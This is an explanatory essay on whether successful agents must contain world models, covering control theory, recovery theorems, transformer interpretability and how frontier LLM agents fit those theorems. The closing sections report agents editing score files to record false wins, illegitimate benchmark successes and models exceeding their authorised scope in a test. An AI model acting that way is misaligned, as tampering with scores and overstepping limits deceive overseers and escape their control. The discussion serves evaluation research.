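If a small error is acceptable, the controller doesn't need an internal model. It could just multiply the current error by a constant $k$. Substituting $u=ke$ into $e=d-u$ gives

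$$e=\frac{d}{1+k}.$$

With $k=99$, the car is 0.1 km/h too slow on the hill, which is 1% of the disturbance. With the worn engine it is 0.12 km/h too slow. The amplifier has no memory, and it also leaves a 1% error on rolling hills of any frequency. An engineer could not tell from inspecting it which disturbances it was built to cancel.

Even so, a small error does force something. For any linear controller, let $L$ be the loop gain at frequency $\omega$, the factor by which a signal changes on one trip through the controller and the plant. It is a complex number because the trip can also shift the signal in time. The fraction of the disturbance that remains is $1/|1+L|$, and $|1+L|$ is at most $1+|L|$. To keep this fraction at or below $\varepsilon$, the loop therefore needs

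$$|L|\ \ge\ \frac1\varepsilon-1.$$

The minimum gain is 9 for an error of 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. It grows to infinity as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, which recovers the exact principle. The bound is nearly tight, because a gain of $1/\varepsilon+1$ is enough whenever the loop is stable.

This necessity theorem still holds when success is only approximate, and its bound is much better than those in most similar theorems about agents. But it only guarantees high gain at the disturbance's frequency, which an amplifier can provide without any model.

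### Why delay makes structure necessary

Feedback alone reduces errors only if the loop gain is high, and high gain is hard to use in practice. An internal model can remove the errors with a moderate gain. Bin, Huang and colleagues trace these findings to work at Bell Telephone Laboratories by the 1930s.

Delay is one reason to avoid high gain. Suppose the throttle responds to the error from $\tau$ seconds ago. With the amplifier, the error is then $e(t)=d-ke(t-\tau)$. If $k=99$, a shortfall of 10 km/h leads to a correction of 990 km/h, followed by an even larger one in the opposite direction. The error settles only if $k$ is below 1, and then more than half of the disturbance remains. An integrator in the same loop removes the error completely if $K\tau$ is below $\pi/2$.

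A leaky integrator is somewhere between the two. It follows

$$\dot u(t)=-au(t)+Ke(t-\tau).$$

If the error vanished, the throttle would drain away, falling to 37% of its value in $1/a$ seconds. We can call this its holding time. Against a constant disturbance, the leaky integrator has a gain of $K/a$. The delay limits $K$ to roughly $\pi/(2\tau)$, so a high gain requires a small leak and therefore a long holding time:

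| Error allowed | Gain needed | Shortest possible holding time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 5.3 delays |
| 1% | 99 | 63 delays |
| 0.1% | 999 | 636 delays |
| 0 | Infinite | Infinite (a true integrator) |

The smaller a controller's error, the more closely it must match the structure required by the exact theorem. For example, a leaky integrator must be close to a true integrator to keep the error to 1%, and about ten times closer to keep it to 0.1%.

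The holding times apply only to this family of controllers, but an uncertain delay limits every linear controller. Suppose the delay could be up to $D$ seconds longer than expected. In any physical loop, the gain falls below 1 at high enough frequencies. At a frequency where the gain equals 1, some extra delay of less than one cycle would make the correction reinforce the error, so the error would never die away. To prevent this, the gain must be below 1 for all disturbances with a period of $D$ or less, which means more than half of any such disturbance remains.

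Unmodelled dynamics, such as flexing in the drive shaft, cause the same problem because they also shift signals by unknown amounts. The controller therefore can't have high gain at every frequency, so it needs to concentrate gain at the frequencies of the disturbances it has to cancel.

This still doesn't always force a copy of the exosystem. An ordinary integrator contains no oscillator, but with $K$ at half its largest stable value, it leaves an error of about 1% on rolling hills with a period of 800 delays, and less on longer ones. On hills with a period of 20 delays, the error is 42%, which an oscillator tuned to that period could remove.

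### Nonlinear plants

*About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, 2020) distinguishes three standards of success. Asymptotic regulation means the error goes to zero. Approximate regulation means the error eventually stays below some bound $\varepsilon$. Practical regulation means the designer can make $\varepsilon$ as small as desired, though not zero, by adjusting the controller.

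An internal model can still work after a linear plant changes a great deal, as long as the loop stays linear and stable. A disturbance at $\omega$ then causes errors only at $\omega$, and the same oscillator can cancel them. A nonlinear plant can also produce errors at multiples of $\omega$, called harmonics, and the controller may have no oscillator at those frequencies.

Bin, Astolfi and Marconi use this to prove that exact robust regulation is sometimes impossible. They start with a simple linear plant and a sinusoidal disturbance, then add a small continuous function of the exosystem's state. By choosing this function, they can create any combination of a constant and $N$ harmonics with small enough amplitudes. These combinations have $2N+1$ independent amplitudes, so the controller and the exosystem together need at least $2N+1$ state variables to cancel all of them. For example, a controller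 with ten variables and an exosystem with two have 12 in total, but a constant and six harmonics have 13 amplitudes. Since $N$ can be arbitrarily large, no smooth controller with finitely many variables can regulate exactly for every choice of the added function.

A necessity theorem that assumed exact robust regulation would therefore not apply to smooth, finite controllers for this plant, because none of them could meet its premise. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi conclude that approximate regulation is the right aim for uncertain nonlinear systems. They prove that a controller with oscillators at the first $N$ harmonics removes those harmonics from the error, if the loop remains stable and settles into a motion with the same period. The result does not bound the higher harmonics. They also report that existing designs with nonlinear internal models can achieve practical regulation for some classes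 of plant.

These results show what a controller with an internal model can do, but not that every approximately successful controller must have one. The same is true of *Robust Output Regulation of Uncertain Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2026), which constructs an approximate internal model from a Taylor series and proves that a sufficiently accurate one gives approximate regulation. Necessity results still tend to assume exact success. For example, *Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Non-periodic Non-smooth Exogenous Signals* (2025) proves that a successful error-feedback controller must be able to generate all the required signals when the error is zero. For nonlinear systems, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that necessity does not hold universally.

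Eduardo Sontag proved that, under some technical conditions, a nonlinear system contains an internal model of its inputs if its output reacts to sudden changes in the input and then returns exactly to its usual value. He assumes this behavior instead of robustness, and he does not need to divide the system into a plant and a controller, which is often impossible in biology. The bacterium *E. coli* responds this way when the concentration of a nutrient changes, and chemical changes to its receptors act as the integrator.

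Sepulchre and colleagues suggest relaxing the goal differently, by requiring a controller to get only certain discrete events right, such as the moments when a pendulum passes through its lowest point. Many different motions produce the same events, so the internal model would need less calibration. They cite an experiment in which the same neuron was stimulated 25 times. A constant current produced spikes at different times in each trial, whereas a fluctuating current, repeated exactly, produced spikes at nearly the same times. Sepulchre and colleagues acknowledge that event regulation has no theory yet, so nobody knows what structure it would force.

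### A version for arbitrary systems

Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, restates the principle using only sets and functions, which removes the need for linearity. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine the assumptions behind this abstract version. Besides the usual arrangement of environment, plant and controller, it assumes that:

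- the system always reaches its target states eventually and then stays there;
- once it is there, the controller's state changes without any influence from the plant;
- each environment state then occurs together with exactly one state of the whole system.

The first two are enough to prove that the controller models the whole system, meaning that a fixed mapping takes each system state to a controller state and stays correct as both change. The third is needed to show that the controller models the environment alone, and Baltieri and colleagues find it hard to motivate. They also point out that the mapping is part of an outside observer's description, not a mechanism in the controller.

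The second assumption fits approximate success poorly. Baltieri and colleagues note that it fails if there is noise and the target allows a margin of error, because the controller has to keep reacting to stay within the margin. It also fails for the amplifier on rolling hills, whose throttle is always 99 times the current error.

This version has the same loophole as the good regulator theorem. If the plant stays on target without help, a one-state controller meets the assumptions about the controller and counts as a model, because every state of the system maps to that one state. Bin, Huang and colleagues explain that excluding these trivial cases requires a further condition, such as robustness.

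### How far the comparison with trained networks goes

In the hill example, a high-gain amplifier could keep the error small without a model until delay ruled it out. A theorem about the structure of an imperfect network would probably also need a premise that rules out substitutes for a model. A limit on the network's size, for example, might rule out a large lookup table.

But the internal model principle relies on assumptions that don't carry over easily to trained networks. It requires the controller to receive its own error continuously while it runs, and a trained network often gets no such signal in use, even though its training relied on one. The principle also assumes a known class of signals, such as all constants or all sinusoids of one frequency. Nobody can write down an equivalent exosystem (the system that generates the signals) for everything a user might ask a language model.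 The principle also depends on which perturbations are allowed. Exact robust regulation is possible under small linear changes to a plant but can be impossible under small nonlinear ones, so anyone applying the principle to a network would have to specify which changes the network must withstand.

The principle also concerns a different kind of model, a copy of the exosystem. The exosystem runs the same way whatever the controller does, so a copy of it contains no information about the effects of actions. *The Algorithmic Regulator* similarly notes that knowledge of the plant helps to stabilise the loop but that the necessity result concerns only the exosystem. In the model without delay, the integrator works for any engine that speeds the car up when the throttle opens, so it need not encode how strong that effect is. A world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues would have to encode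 the strength of the effect.

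## From information in behaviour to structure inside the model

The internal model principle describes the inside of a controller, but its assumptions fit trained networks badly. The recovery theorems cover a wider range of agents and conclude less about each one. Someone who says that an agent has a world model could mean any of four things:

- The agent's choices carry the information, so an observer could calculate the transition probabilities from them.
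- The agent's internal state keeps the information until the moment of choice.
- Some component represents the information in a readable form, so a simple rule turns the state of that component into a probability.
- The agent's computation uses that component, so altering it changes the agent's choices in the way that a change in the environment would.

Recovery theorems prove only that the choices carry the information.

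### Three agents that place the same bets

Take the machine on which pressing A turns the red lamp green with probability $p=0.3$, and the bets on how many of 50 attempts will succeed. The best opening is B when the goal's number $k$ is 14 or less and A when it is 15 or more. Three very different agents could all get this right:

- A planner stores the number 0.3. When it receives a goal, it calculates each side's chance of winning and picks the better side.
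- A reactive agent stores the cut-off 15 and compares $k$ with it.
- A lookup table stores the right opening for each of the 51 values of $k$.

Recovery returns the same estimate, 0.30, for all three agents. But suppose someone edits each agent's internals to make it bet as if $p$ were 0.6, which would move the switch from 15 to 30. In the planner, they would change one number, and all its bets would shift, including those on seven attempts or a hundred. In the reactive agent, they would change the cut-off, but the separate cut-offs for other numbers of attempts would stay the same. In the table, they would have to rewrite 15 entries, none of which represents $p$ on its own.

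| | Lookup table | Reactive agent | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choices carry $p$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent keeps $p$ until it chooses | Yes, spread over 51 entries | Yes | Yes |
| A component represents $p$ readably | No | Yes, as 15 out of 50 | Yes, as 0.3 |
| Altering the component shifts the bets as a change in $p$ would | No such component | Only for bets on 50 attempts | For all bets |

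A theorem that makes assumptions only about an agent's choices can't distinguish between agents that make the same choices, so it can't prove the claims in the last two rows.

In this example $p$ never changes, so the agents' builder could put the answers in from the start. Memory matters when each machine has a different $p$ and the agent has to learn it by watching. A lookup table can do this too. It needs about 53 million entries to cover every possible sequence of results from 20 presses and every value of $k$. If it uses only the number of successes, it needs 1,071 entries, and that count serves as its memory.

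### Bets on future observations

Nayebi tries to prove something about memory by considering agents that can't see the state of their environment, only observations that depend on it. The earlier bets don't work as well here, because the chance of winning may depend on a state the agent can't identify. Nayebi replaces them with bets on observations. Each bet is on a test, which consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a set of results that count as success, such as "press A three times and see green at least twice". After some history of observations and actions, the agent's only choice is whether to predict success or failure. The environment then carries out the actions.

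Theorem 2 limits how often an agent with low average regret can give the wrong report on clear-cut bets. If a fraction $q$ of all bets are clear-cut, the average probability of a wrong report on them is at most

$$\frac{\bar\delta}{q\,c},$$

where $c$ is again the smallest regret that a wrong choice on a clear-cut bet can cause.

Suppose half the bets are clear-cut, meaning that one side has at least a 75% chance, which makes $c$ about 0.67. If the agent's average regret is 5%, it gives the wrong report on at most 15% of the clear-cut bets. This result nearly restates the premise, since wrong reports on clear-cut bets cause most of the regret. Nayebi also requires that both "yes" and "no" be the clear answer reasonably often, because otherwise an agent could do well by always saying "yes".

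Even an agent that gets every bet right may not reveal the probabilities. Nayebi proves this in Proposition 1 with an environment that has four hidden states. It works like a sealed box with buttons and a blank display. After the first press, whichever button is used, the display shows either 0 forever, with some probability $r$ above 1/2, or 1 forever. The best report is "yes" whenever an unbroken row of zeros would count as success, and "no" otherwise. This is true whether $r$ is 0.51 or 0.99, so any estimate based on the agent's reports must be wrong by at least 0.24 in one of the two cases. Unlike with the lamp, longer tests don't help, because every later digit repeats the first.

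Theorem 3 solves this by changing the alternative. The agent now chooses between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance $\lambda$ of winning. The outsider repeats the question with $K$ evenly spaced values of $\lambda$, and the fraction of times that the agent prefers the test is an estimate of the test's probability. Averaged over histories and tests,

$$\text{mean squared error}\ \le\ 2\bar\delta+\frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

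With $K=10$, an average regret of 5% allows a root-mean-square error of 0.32, and 0.5% allows 0.11. A perfect agent could still produce an error of 0.05, because the lotteries are 0.1 apart. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 gives an error of 0.29, so the bound is better than guessing only when the regret is below about 4%. Adding more lotteries barely changes this threshold.

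The bound is weak mainly because wrong beliefs cause the agent little regret. An agent that believes a probability is 0.3 when it is actually 0.5 makes mistakes only on lotteries between those values, where the two options are nearly equally good. Its average regret is only 4%. The theorem allows an error of up to 0.29 at that level of regret, which isn't far above the actual error of 0.2.

Theorem 3 estimates one test at a time. Nayebi's Theorem 4 recovers rules for updating all the predictions together, if those predictions depend linearly on a small set of core tests. But it requires very low average regret: with two core tests, two actions and two possible observations, at most 0.5% when $K=10$, and usually less.

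### What a memory must not merge

The results so far cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's reports. Nayebi's Theorem 5 is about the agent's memory, defined as whatever the agent's choices depend on besides the current test.

Suppose an agent has been watching one of two machines. A works 80% of the time on one and 20% of the time on the other. The lamp is now red on both, so the current observation doesn't distinguish them. If the agent's memory is in the same state after either history, the agent has to give the same answer for both machines about whether A will work next. That answer is wrong for one of them, where it wins 20% of the time instead of 80%, a regret of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The agent's average regret over the two histories is therefore 0.375, and choosing at random wouldn't lower it.

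In general, let $q$ now be the chance that a randomly chosen pair of histories leaves the memory in the same state while a randomly chosen test has clear and opposite answers after the two. Then

$$\bar\delta\ \ge\ \frac{c\,q}{2}.$$

In the example, $c$ is 0.75. If every pair contains one history from each machine and every test is about A, an agent with an average regret of 3% can confuse the machines in at most 8% of pairs. If only one test in ten is about A, an agent with the same regret can confuse them in up to 80% of pairs.

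This theorem establishes that the internal state keeps the information, at least when the tests depend on it often enough, but not that the information is in a readable form. An agent that records everything it sees is never in the same memory state after two different histories, so it would satisfy the theorem without having worked out anything from the recording.

Nayebi also applies the theorem to tests that fall into separate blocks, and shows that memory must keep the distinctions that matter for each block. The paper calls this result "informational modularity", but it doesn't imply that the agent has separate modules, because an undivided memory could keep all of these distinctions.

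### Hidden states and hidden domains

Cifuentes's theorem about hidden states covers even agents that see nothing and so have nothing to remember. Their knowledge of $p$ must therefore be in the rule that chooses the opening, but the theorem does not establish how it got there. Cifuentes also points out that pressing at random after the opening is optimal only because the goals have no time limit. With a penalty for taking longer, the result might be false.

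*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers agents that have to learn about a hidden domain from experience. Two domains might differ in what the buttons do, for example. Theorem 1 concerns a state that every near-optimal agent passes through and where the two domains require different actions. If an agent performs close enough to the best possible in both domains, the probability distribution of its memory in that state must differ between them. Suppose the wrong action lowers the score by 0.5, the agent always reaches the state, and its total score is within 0.05 of the best in each domain. If we ignore discounting, the total variation distance between the two distributions must be at least 0.8. If the domains were equally likely, someone who could inspect the memory in that state could then identify the domain correctly at least 90% of the time.

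The paper's experiment uses a corridor that leads to a fork. In one domain the "up" and "down" buttons work normally, and in the other they are swapped. The agent knows which arm to aim for but not which domain it is in. Across eight training runs, an agent without memory succeeded 19% of the time on average, and agents with memory 75–88% of the time. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to identify the domain from the agent's internal activity at the fork. On the first visit, the classifier was right 48% of the time for every agent, no better than chance. On later visits, it was right 97–100% of the time for agents with memory and 50% for the one without.

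This is good evidence that those agents remembered what the buttons did in a form that is easy to read. But it doesn't really test the theorem, which compares the agent with the best policy for each domain. That policy takes the correct arm on its first visit. An agent that hasn't yet tried the buttons can only guess, so no agent in this experiment could meet the theorem's premise without being told the domain.

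Under Theorem 2 in the same paper, a decoder can recover approximate transition probabilities from the agent's memory if the memory contains enough information to estimate the value of each action for a set of goals. The values for those goals are averages over the possible next states, so the premise contains most of the conclusion. In the experiment, a decoder trained on the memory of one recurrent network predicted the state after the fork with an error rate of 17%, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common state. The experiment didn't test whether the agent uses this information to predict anything.

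### When two memories must match

Nayebi's Corollary 5 gives conditions under which two agents' memories must be the same up to a relabelling. After any history, each test has a clear "yes" answer, a clear "no" answer or no clear answer. The corollary assumes that both agents' regret tends to zero, and that whenever two histories give different lists of answers, at least one test has a clear "yes" after one history and a clear "no" after the other. It also assumes that both memories are minimal, so that two histories with the same list always lead to the same memory state.

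Minimality is a strong assumption. Suppose the only test is whether A will work next, and an answer is clear if its probability is at least 75%. If A has an 80% chance of working after one history and a 95% chance after another, the clear answer is "yes" in both cases, so a minimal memory can't distinguish the two histories. An agent that remembers how often A has worked would violate the assumption because its memory does distinguish them.

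Trained networks probably don't satisfy it, because their regret doesn't reach zero and ordinary training doesn't explicitly penalize remembering unnecessary details. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained to predict the next turn of a taxi making random trips through Manhattan. They found separate directions in its internal activity for 4,516 intersections. A minimal memory for judging whether the next move is legal would need only 104 states, one for each possible set of legal moves. Judging longer routes would take more states, so the number of intersections doesn't settle whether the network remembers more than it needs. However, the network also computed the taxi's position partly from records of several earlier positions, which a minimal memory would have discarded.

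Intersections with the same legal moves tended to have similar representations. For 91% of intersections, the representation was closer to the average for its own group than to the average for any other group. The network seems to have brought the representations within each group closer together without merging them.

Even if two agents' memories matched up to a relabelling, the relabelling could be so complicated that information easy to read in one agent is almost impossible to find in the other. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. They found that it represented the board by rows, columns and boxes rather than cell by cell as a person might expect. Whether a component counts as readable therefore depends partly on whether researchers look for the structure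 the model uses.

### Limits on size, time and training

One way to rule out the lookup table is to limit the agent's size. For a world with 20 states and five actions, at depth 101, the answers to the 102,000 diagnostic goals take one bit each, or about 13 kilobytes in total, which almost any modern network could store. But the wider family of goals that join two sequences has about $2^{20,200}$ members, and no physical table could store an answer for each. A proof about structure could therefore need a broad family of tasks, even though the recovery proof doesn't.

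Even if we rule out the table, the agent may not be a planner. To choose between $r$ successes in a row and $s$ failures in a row, it could store $\log(1-p)/\log p$ for each transition and compare it with $r/s$, without simulating any steps. Proving that the agent plans would require showing that every small enough program with good performance also plans, and none of the theorems above addresses this.

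A limit on computing time might favour the table, because the planner has to calculate the odds for each new goal, while an agent with a table only has to look up an entry. Whether a limit favours the planner or the table may therefore depend on the kind of limit.

Another approach is to make assumptions about training. If training reliably found the most compact solution, we might expect a network that predicted planets' orbits well to learn the law of gravity instead of many separate rules. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with a transformer trained on simulated solar systems. It accurately predicted orbits, even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small dataset of the forces acting on the planets. Its predictions of the remaining forces were poor and implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the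 data they used.

Their general method, the inductive bias probe, can distinguish agents that behave identically on their original tasks, because it looks at how they learn new ones. The researchers choose a candidate world model with a finite set of states and give each state a random label, 0 or 1. They train the network on a few labelled examples, see how it labels other inputs, and repeat this with many sets of labels. They then calculate two scores:

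- how often the network gives the same label to two inputs that are in the same state;
- how often it gives different labels to two inputs that are in different states.

A network that generalised perfectly by state would score 1 on the first measure and about 0.5 on the second, because two states get different random labels half the time. A network that always gave the same label would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second. In experiments with the board game Othello and with simple movement problems, networks tended to generalise by which moves were legal next rather than by the full state.

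These results are evidence against assuming that good prediction leads to a compact world model. They don't prove that the networks lacked one, because further training may fail to use information that a network already has. Conversely, Vafa and colleagues point out that ordinary probes may recover several different descriptions of the state from the same internal activity without showing which one the network uses.

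### Editing a network's map

Researchers can find out which information a network uses by changing its internal activity and seeing how its behaviour changes. The taxi network studied by Beckmann and colleagues is a good test case because its behaviour had suggested that it had no coherent map. Vafa and colleagues trained the network in 2024 and found that 99% of its turns were legal, but the street map they reconstructed from its routes looked little like Manhattan.

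Beckmann and colleagues found a much better map inside the network. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from its internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the activity to move the taxi's apparent position to an intersection next to its destination, and checked whether the network chose the turn that would reach the destination from there. By the lenient standard of working at least once, this succeeded for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. In a stricter test of the streets, they inserted an intersection and a move, and the correct next intersection was strengthened more than any other for 76.6% of streets.

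They also found a component that represented the direction of the destination. When they set it to a particular direction, the taxi followed that direction over the next 12 moves with a median deviation of 18°. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but often failed to reach distant destinations.

The network contained a fairly accurate map and used it, but its behaviour suggested a poor one because its choices did not reliably reflect the map. On trips much longer than those in training, 8.5% of the routes included an illegal move. The network's signal for its current position had become weak, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. Removing the interference cut the probability of an illegal move by 63–90%, depending on the type of failure. The lookup table, by contrast, makes perfect choices but has no readable map.

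*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a similar intervention on transformers that had learned to track the beliefs of interacting agents. The researchers replaced the representation of one agent's beliefs with the one that a different sequence would have produced. The edited network then predicted the next item of that different sequence almost as well as an unedited network predicts the next item of the sequence it was given.

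An edit that has no effect is weaker evidence, because the researchers may have edited too little of the network. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that a network trained on Othello builds and uses its representation of the board across several layers. Researchers may therefore need to edit several layers to control the network's moves, even if they can read the board from one.

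### Is this evidence circular?

Richens and colleagues object to this use of interventions. Researchers conclude that a network has a world model if, after an edit, it behaves consistently, as though the world had changed. But Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that behaves well under a large enough set of changes must have a causal model. Richens and colleagues therefore argue that requiring consistent behaviour amounts to assuming that the agent has such a model, and that using this requirement to show that it has one "risks circular reasoning". They also point out that when researchers train a probe to find particular states, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or in both.

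Researchers observed that the network behaved consistently in these experiments; they did not assume it, so the argument is not circular. The edits could have failed. Changing one entry in the lookup table, for example, would change one bet and leave the other 50 unchanged. If consistent behaviour requires a causal model, observing it is a good reason to think the agent has one.

The objection is stronger against the way researchers choose their edits. Someone who tries many layers, directions and strengths, and reports the edit that worked, has used consistency to decide what counts as the world model. Researchers can guard against this by choosing an edit on some inputs and testing it on others, and by comparing it with random edits of the same size. Beckmann and colleagues made that comparison when they repaired the network's illegal moves. Researchers can also look for effects that played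 no part in choosing the edit. For example, one edit removed the taxi's sense of direction but left its turns legal, whereas an edit that merely damaged the network would probably have impaired both.

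## Whether frontier language models meet the assumptions

The taxi and Sudoku networks worked in small, fixed worlds that researchers could describe completely, while frontier language models usually work in messier ones. Many now run as agents, where a program gives the model a task, carries out the commands it writes and shows it the results until the model reports that it has finished. Richens and colleagues note that the goals in their theorem include following instructions, which is what people usually want from AI agents. But the theorem also makes assumptions about the environment and how the agent chooses actions.

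### What counts as the agent

A language model's weights only assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To act, the model also needs a rule for choosing among tokens, a prompt, some tools and often a store of notes. Developers call the software that supplies these a harness. The policy in a necessity theorem is the combined behavior of the model and the harness.

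A failure rate measured with one harness doesn't carry over to another, because the harness can make a large difference. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a specialised harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Performance also depends on how much the model can reason before answering. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that when GPT-5.5 can't write out its reasoning first, it correctly answers about half of the questions that take a person three minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which could reason at length and use tools, succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), although the two models were tested on different tasks.

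The harness also affects where the world model is. If the agent's folder contains a manual that lists button A's success rate as 30%, the agent's bets will reveal that rate, but the information may be only in the manual. Recovery can't distinguish information in the weights from information in the manual, so a tester who wants to know what the weights contain has to remove the manual.

In one respect, language models meet the theorems' assumptions better than animals or people do. A tester can start a fresh copy for each of thousands of questions, so no answer affects the next.

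### States, actions and the environment

One could treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Most transitions are then trivial, because writing a token just adds it to the text. The diagnostic goals also require the agent to return to earlier states, which it can't do because the text never gets shorter.

It usually makes more sense to treat each command as an action and the contents of the computer as the state. There are finitely many states, but a single megabyte of storage has $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible contents. If the agent can browse the web or send email, the state also has to include the people and machines at the other end, which nobody can list.

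| Assumption | In ordinary use | In a purpose-built test |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | Holds for a computer, but there are far too many to test | Easy to arrange |
| Fixed transition probabilities | Fails, because websites, software and people change | Easy to arrange |
| Every state reachable from every other | Fails after irreversible actions, such as sending an email | Possible with a reset |
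| The agent sees the whole state | Fails | Possible if the state is short enough to print |
| Deterministic choice | Usually fails | Possible with some care |
| Pursuit of any stated goal | Fails for some goals | Only partly possible |
| Bounded failure rate on the diagnostic goals | Unknown | Measurable |

Some repairs restore one assumption but break another. If a website behaves differently from one week to the next, adding the date to the state can restore fixed probabilities, but then no state ever recurs. Adding a log of everything the agent has done also prevents states from recurring. In a closed test, a reset command is a better solution. If the agent can reach every other state from the starting state, and the reset always returns it to the start, then it can reach any state from any other.

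Full observation is the easiest assumption to drop, because Cifuentes proved a version of the theorem for hidden states. But the goals in that version refer to the true state, so the tester must see that state even if the agent doesn't.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) treats randomised policies as the standard case, and language models normally pick their tokens at random from the probabilities they calculate. If the tester fixes the random seed, the same question always gets the same answer, so the policy counts as deterministic. The agent still makes mistakes, and the seed determines which questions it gets wrong. If an agent has a 1% chance of a careless opening on each of the 51 bets for one transition, it has a 40% chance of making at least one, and one careless opening on a lopsided bet is enough to push the failure rate close to 1.

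Running the model several times and taking the majority answer helps more. If each run picks the right opening 70% of the time, the majority of nine runs is right 90% of the time. The agent that meets the premise is then the group of nine runs, not the single run a customer would use.

### When the agent does not pursue the stated goal

In the proofs, goals are formulas with exactly one meaning. Researchers have trained some agents to accept arbitrary goals in this formal language, and Richens and colleagues suggest trying to recover world models from those agents. A language model instead receives its goal as a sentence. One line of English can express a diagnostic goal whose formula would be enormously long, but the premise is about how the agent responds to the goal itself, and the sentence can fail to convey that goal.

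Suppose a model opens with A when the goal is worded "at most 15 of the 50 attempts" and with B when it is worded "no more than 30% of the 50 attempts". Both wordings describe the same goal, so the model has no single policy for it. A tester could word every goal in the same way, but would then learn only about goals worded that way.

Misreading is harder to detect. On the machine where A works with probability 0.3, an agent that reads "at most" as "fewer than" switches at 16 instead of 15, which changes the estimate from 0.30 to 0.32. An agent that confuses successes with failures switches at 35, and the estimate is 0.70. Both agents know the machine perfectly. From the openings alone, the tester can't tell the second agent from one that read the goal correctly and believes that A works 70% of the time. Including a few transitions that the agent certainly knows, such as the toss of a fair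 coin, would catch some misreadings. It wouldn't catch the confusion of successes with failures, because the estimate for a fair coin is the same when heads and tails are swapped, so a loaded die would be better.

Refusals violate the premise most severely, because refusing even one achievable goal makes the failure rate 1. They are also likely to involve dangerous commands, which the tester may care about most. The diagnostic goals for a transition require the agent to attempt it repeatedly, so if the transition is "this command destroys a customer's records", the agent has to run the command 50 times. A well-behaved agent might well refuse unless it trusts that the customer is simulated, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing about its knowledge of that command.

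An agent may also pursue a high score instead of the goal. If it can edit the file in which a simulator counts successes, it can record a win on any bet whichever button it presses first, so its first press need not depend on $p$. A tester who trusts the file will measure a failure rate of zero, and the formula in Theorem 1 will then give a tight but false bound.

This problem occurs in existing tests. Metavert reports that among runs scored as successes on software tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% illegitimate. If that share applied to a model with a 50% score on such tasks, its legitimate success rate would be at most 42%. These runs should count as failures when testing the premise, since counting them as successes makes the failure rate look too low. But they aren't necessarily evidence of poor understanding, because an agent that found a way to cheat may have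 understood its environment very well.

Agents can also achieve the goal by forbidden means. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. These are the company's own figures for a single test. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't count such behaviour as failure. Its goals leave out the logical operator for "always", so they don't include standing rules such as "never touch another machine", and an agent that broke such a rule every time could still have a failure rate of zero.

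### What time horizons measure

The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time. METR uses over a hundred software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.

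The horizons have grown quickly. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

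The longest horizons are also the least certain. METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time, and the November update added longer tasks. Earlier, when METR (2026) switched to a new task set and new software, its estimates for 14 models shifted somewhat, mostly within the old margins of error.

It is tempting to read the horizon as the goal depth $n$ and the success rate as $1-\delta$. Neither works.

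Depth counts sub-goals that have to be achieved in order, so the time a task takes a human doesn't measure its depth. A clerk who copies a thousand entries in eight hours has completed a thousand sub-goals, while a programmer who spends eight hours finding one bug may have completed one. Human time also depends on who does the task. Naam points out that METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster, though the task's depth would be the same for both.

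Although $\delta$ is measured relative to the best possible policy, an absolute success rate still puts an upper bound on it. No policy can succeed more than 100% of the time, so an agent that genuinely succeeds on 46% of its attempts at a task falls short of the best policy by at most 54%. The shortfall is smaller if even the best policy sometimes fails through bad luck.

The bigger problem is that $\delta$ is a maximum over goals, while the published figures are averages. Eight runs per task are too few to estimate the success rate on each task precisely. If a model succeeds in all eight, its true success rate could still be as low as 69% (at 95% confidence). Models also fail completely on some of the newest tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and that its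 staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Assuming that some policy could design a useful evaluation, $\delta$ is near 1 for any family of goals that includes this task. It is also unclear how to write "a useful evaluation" as a set of acceptable states.

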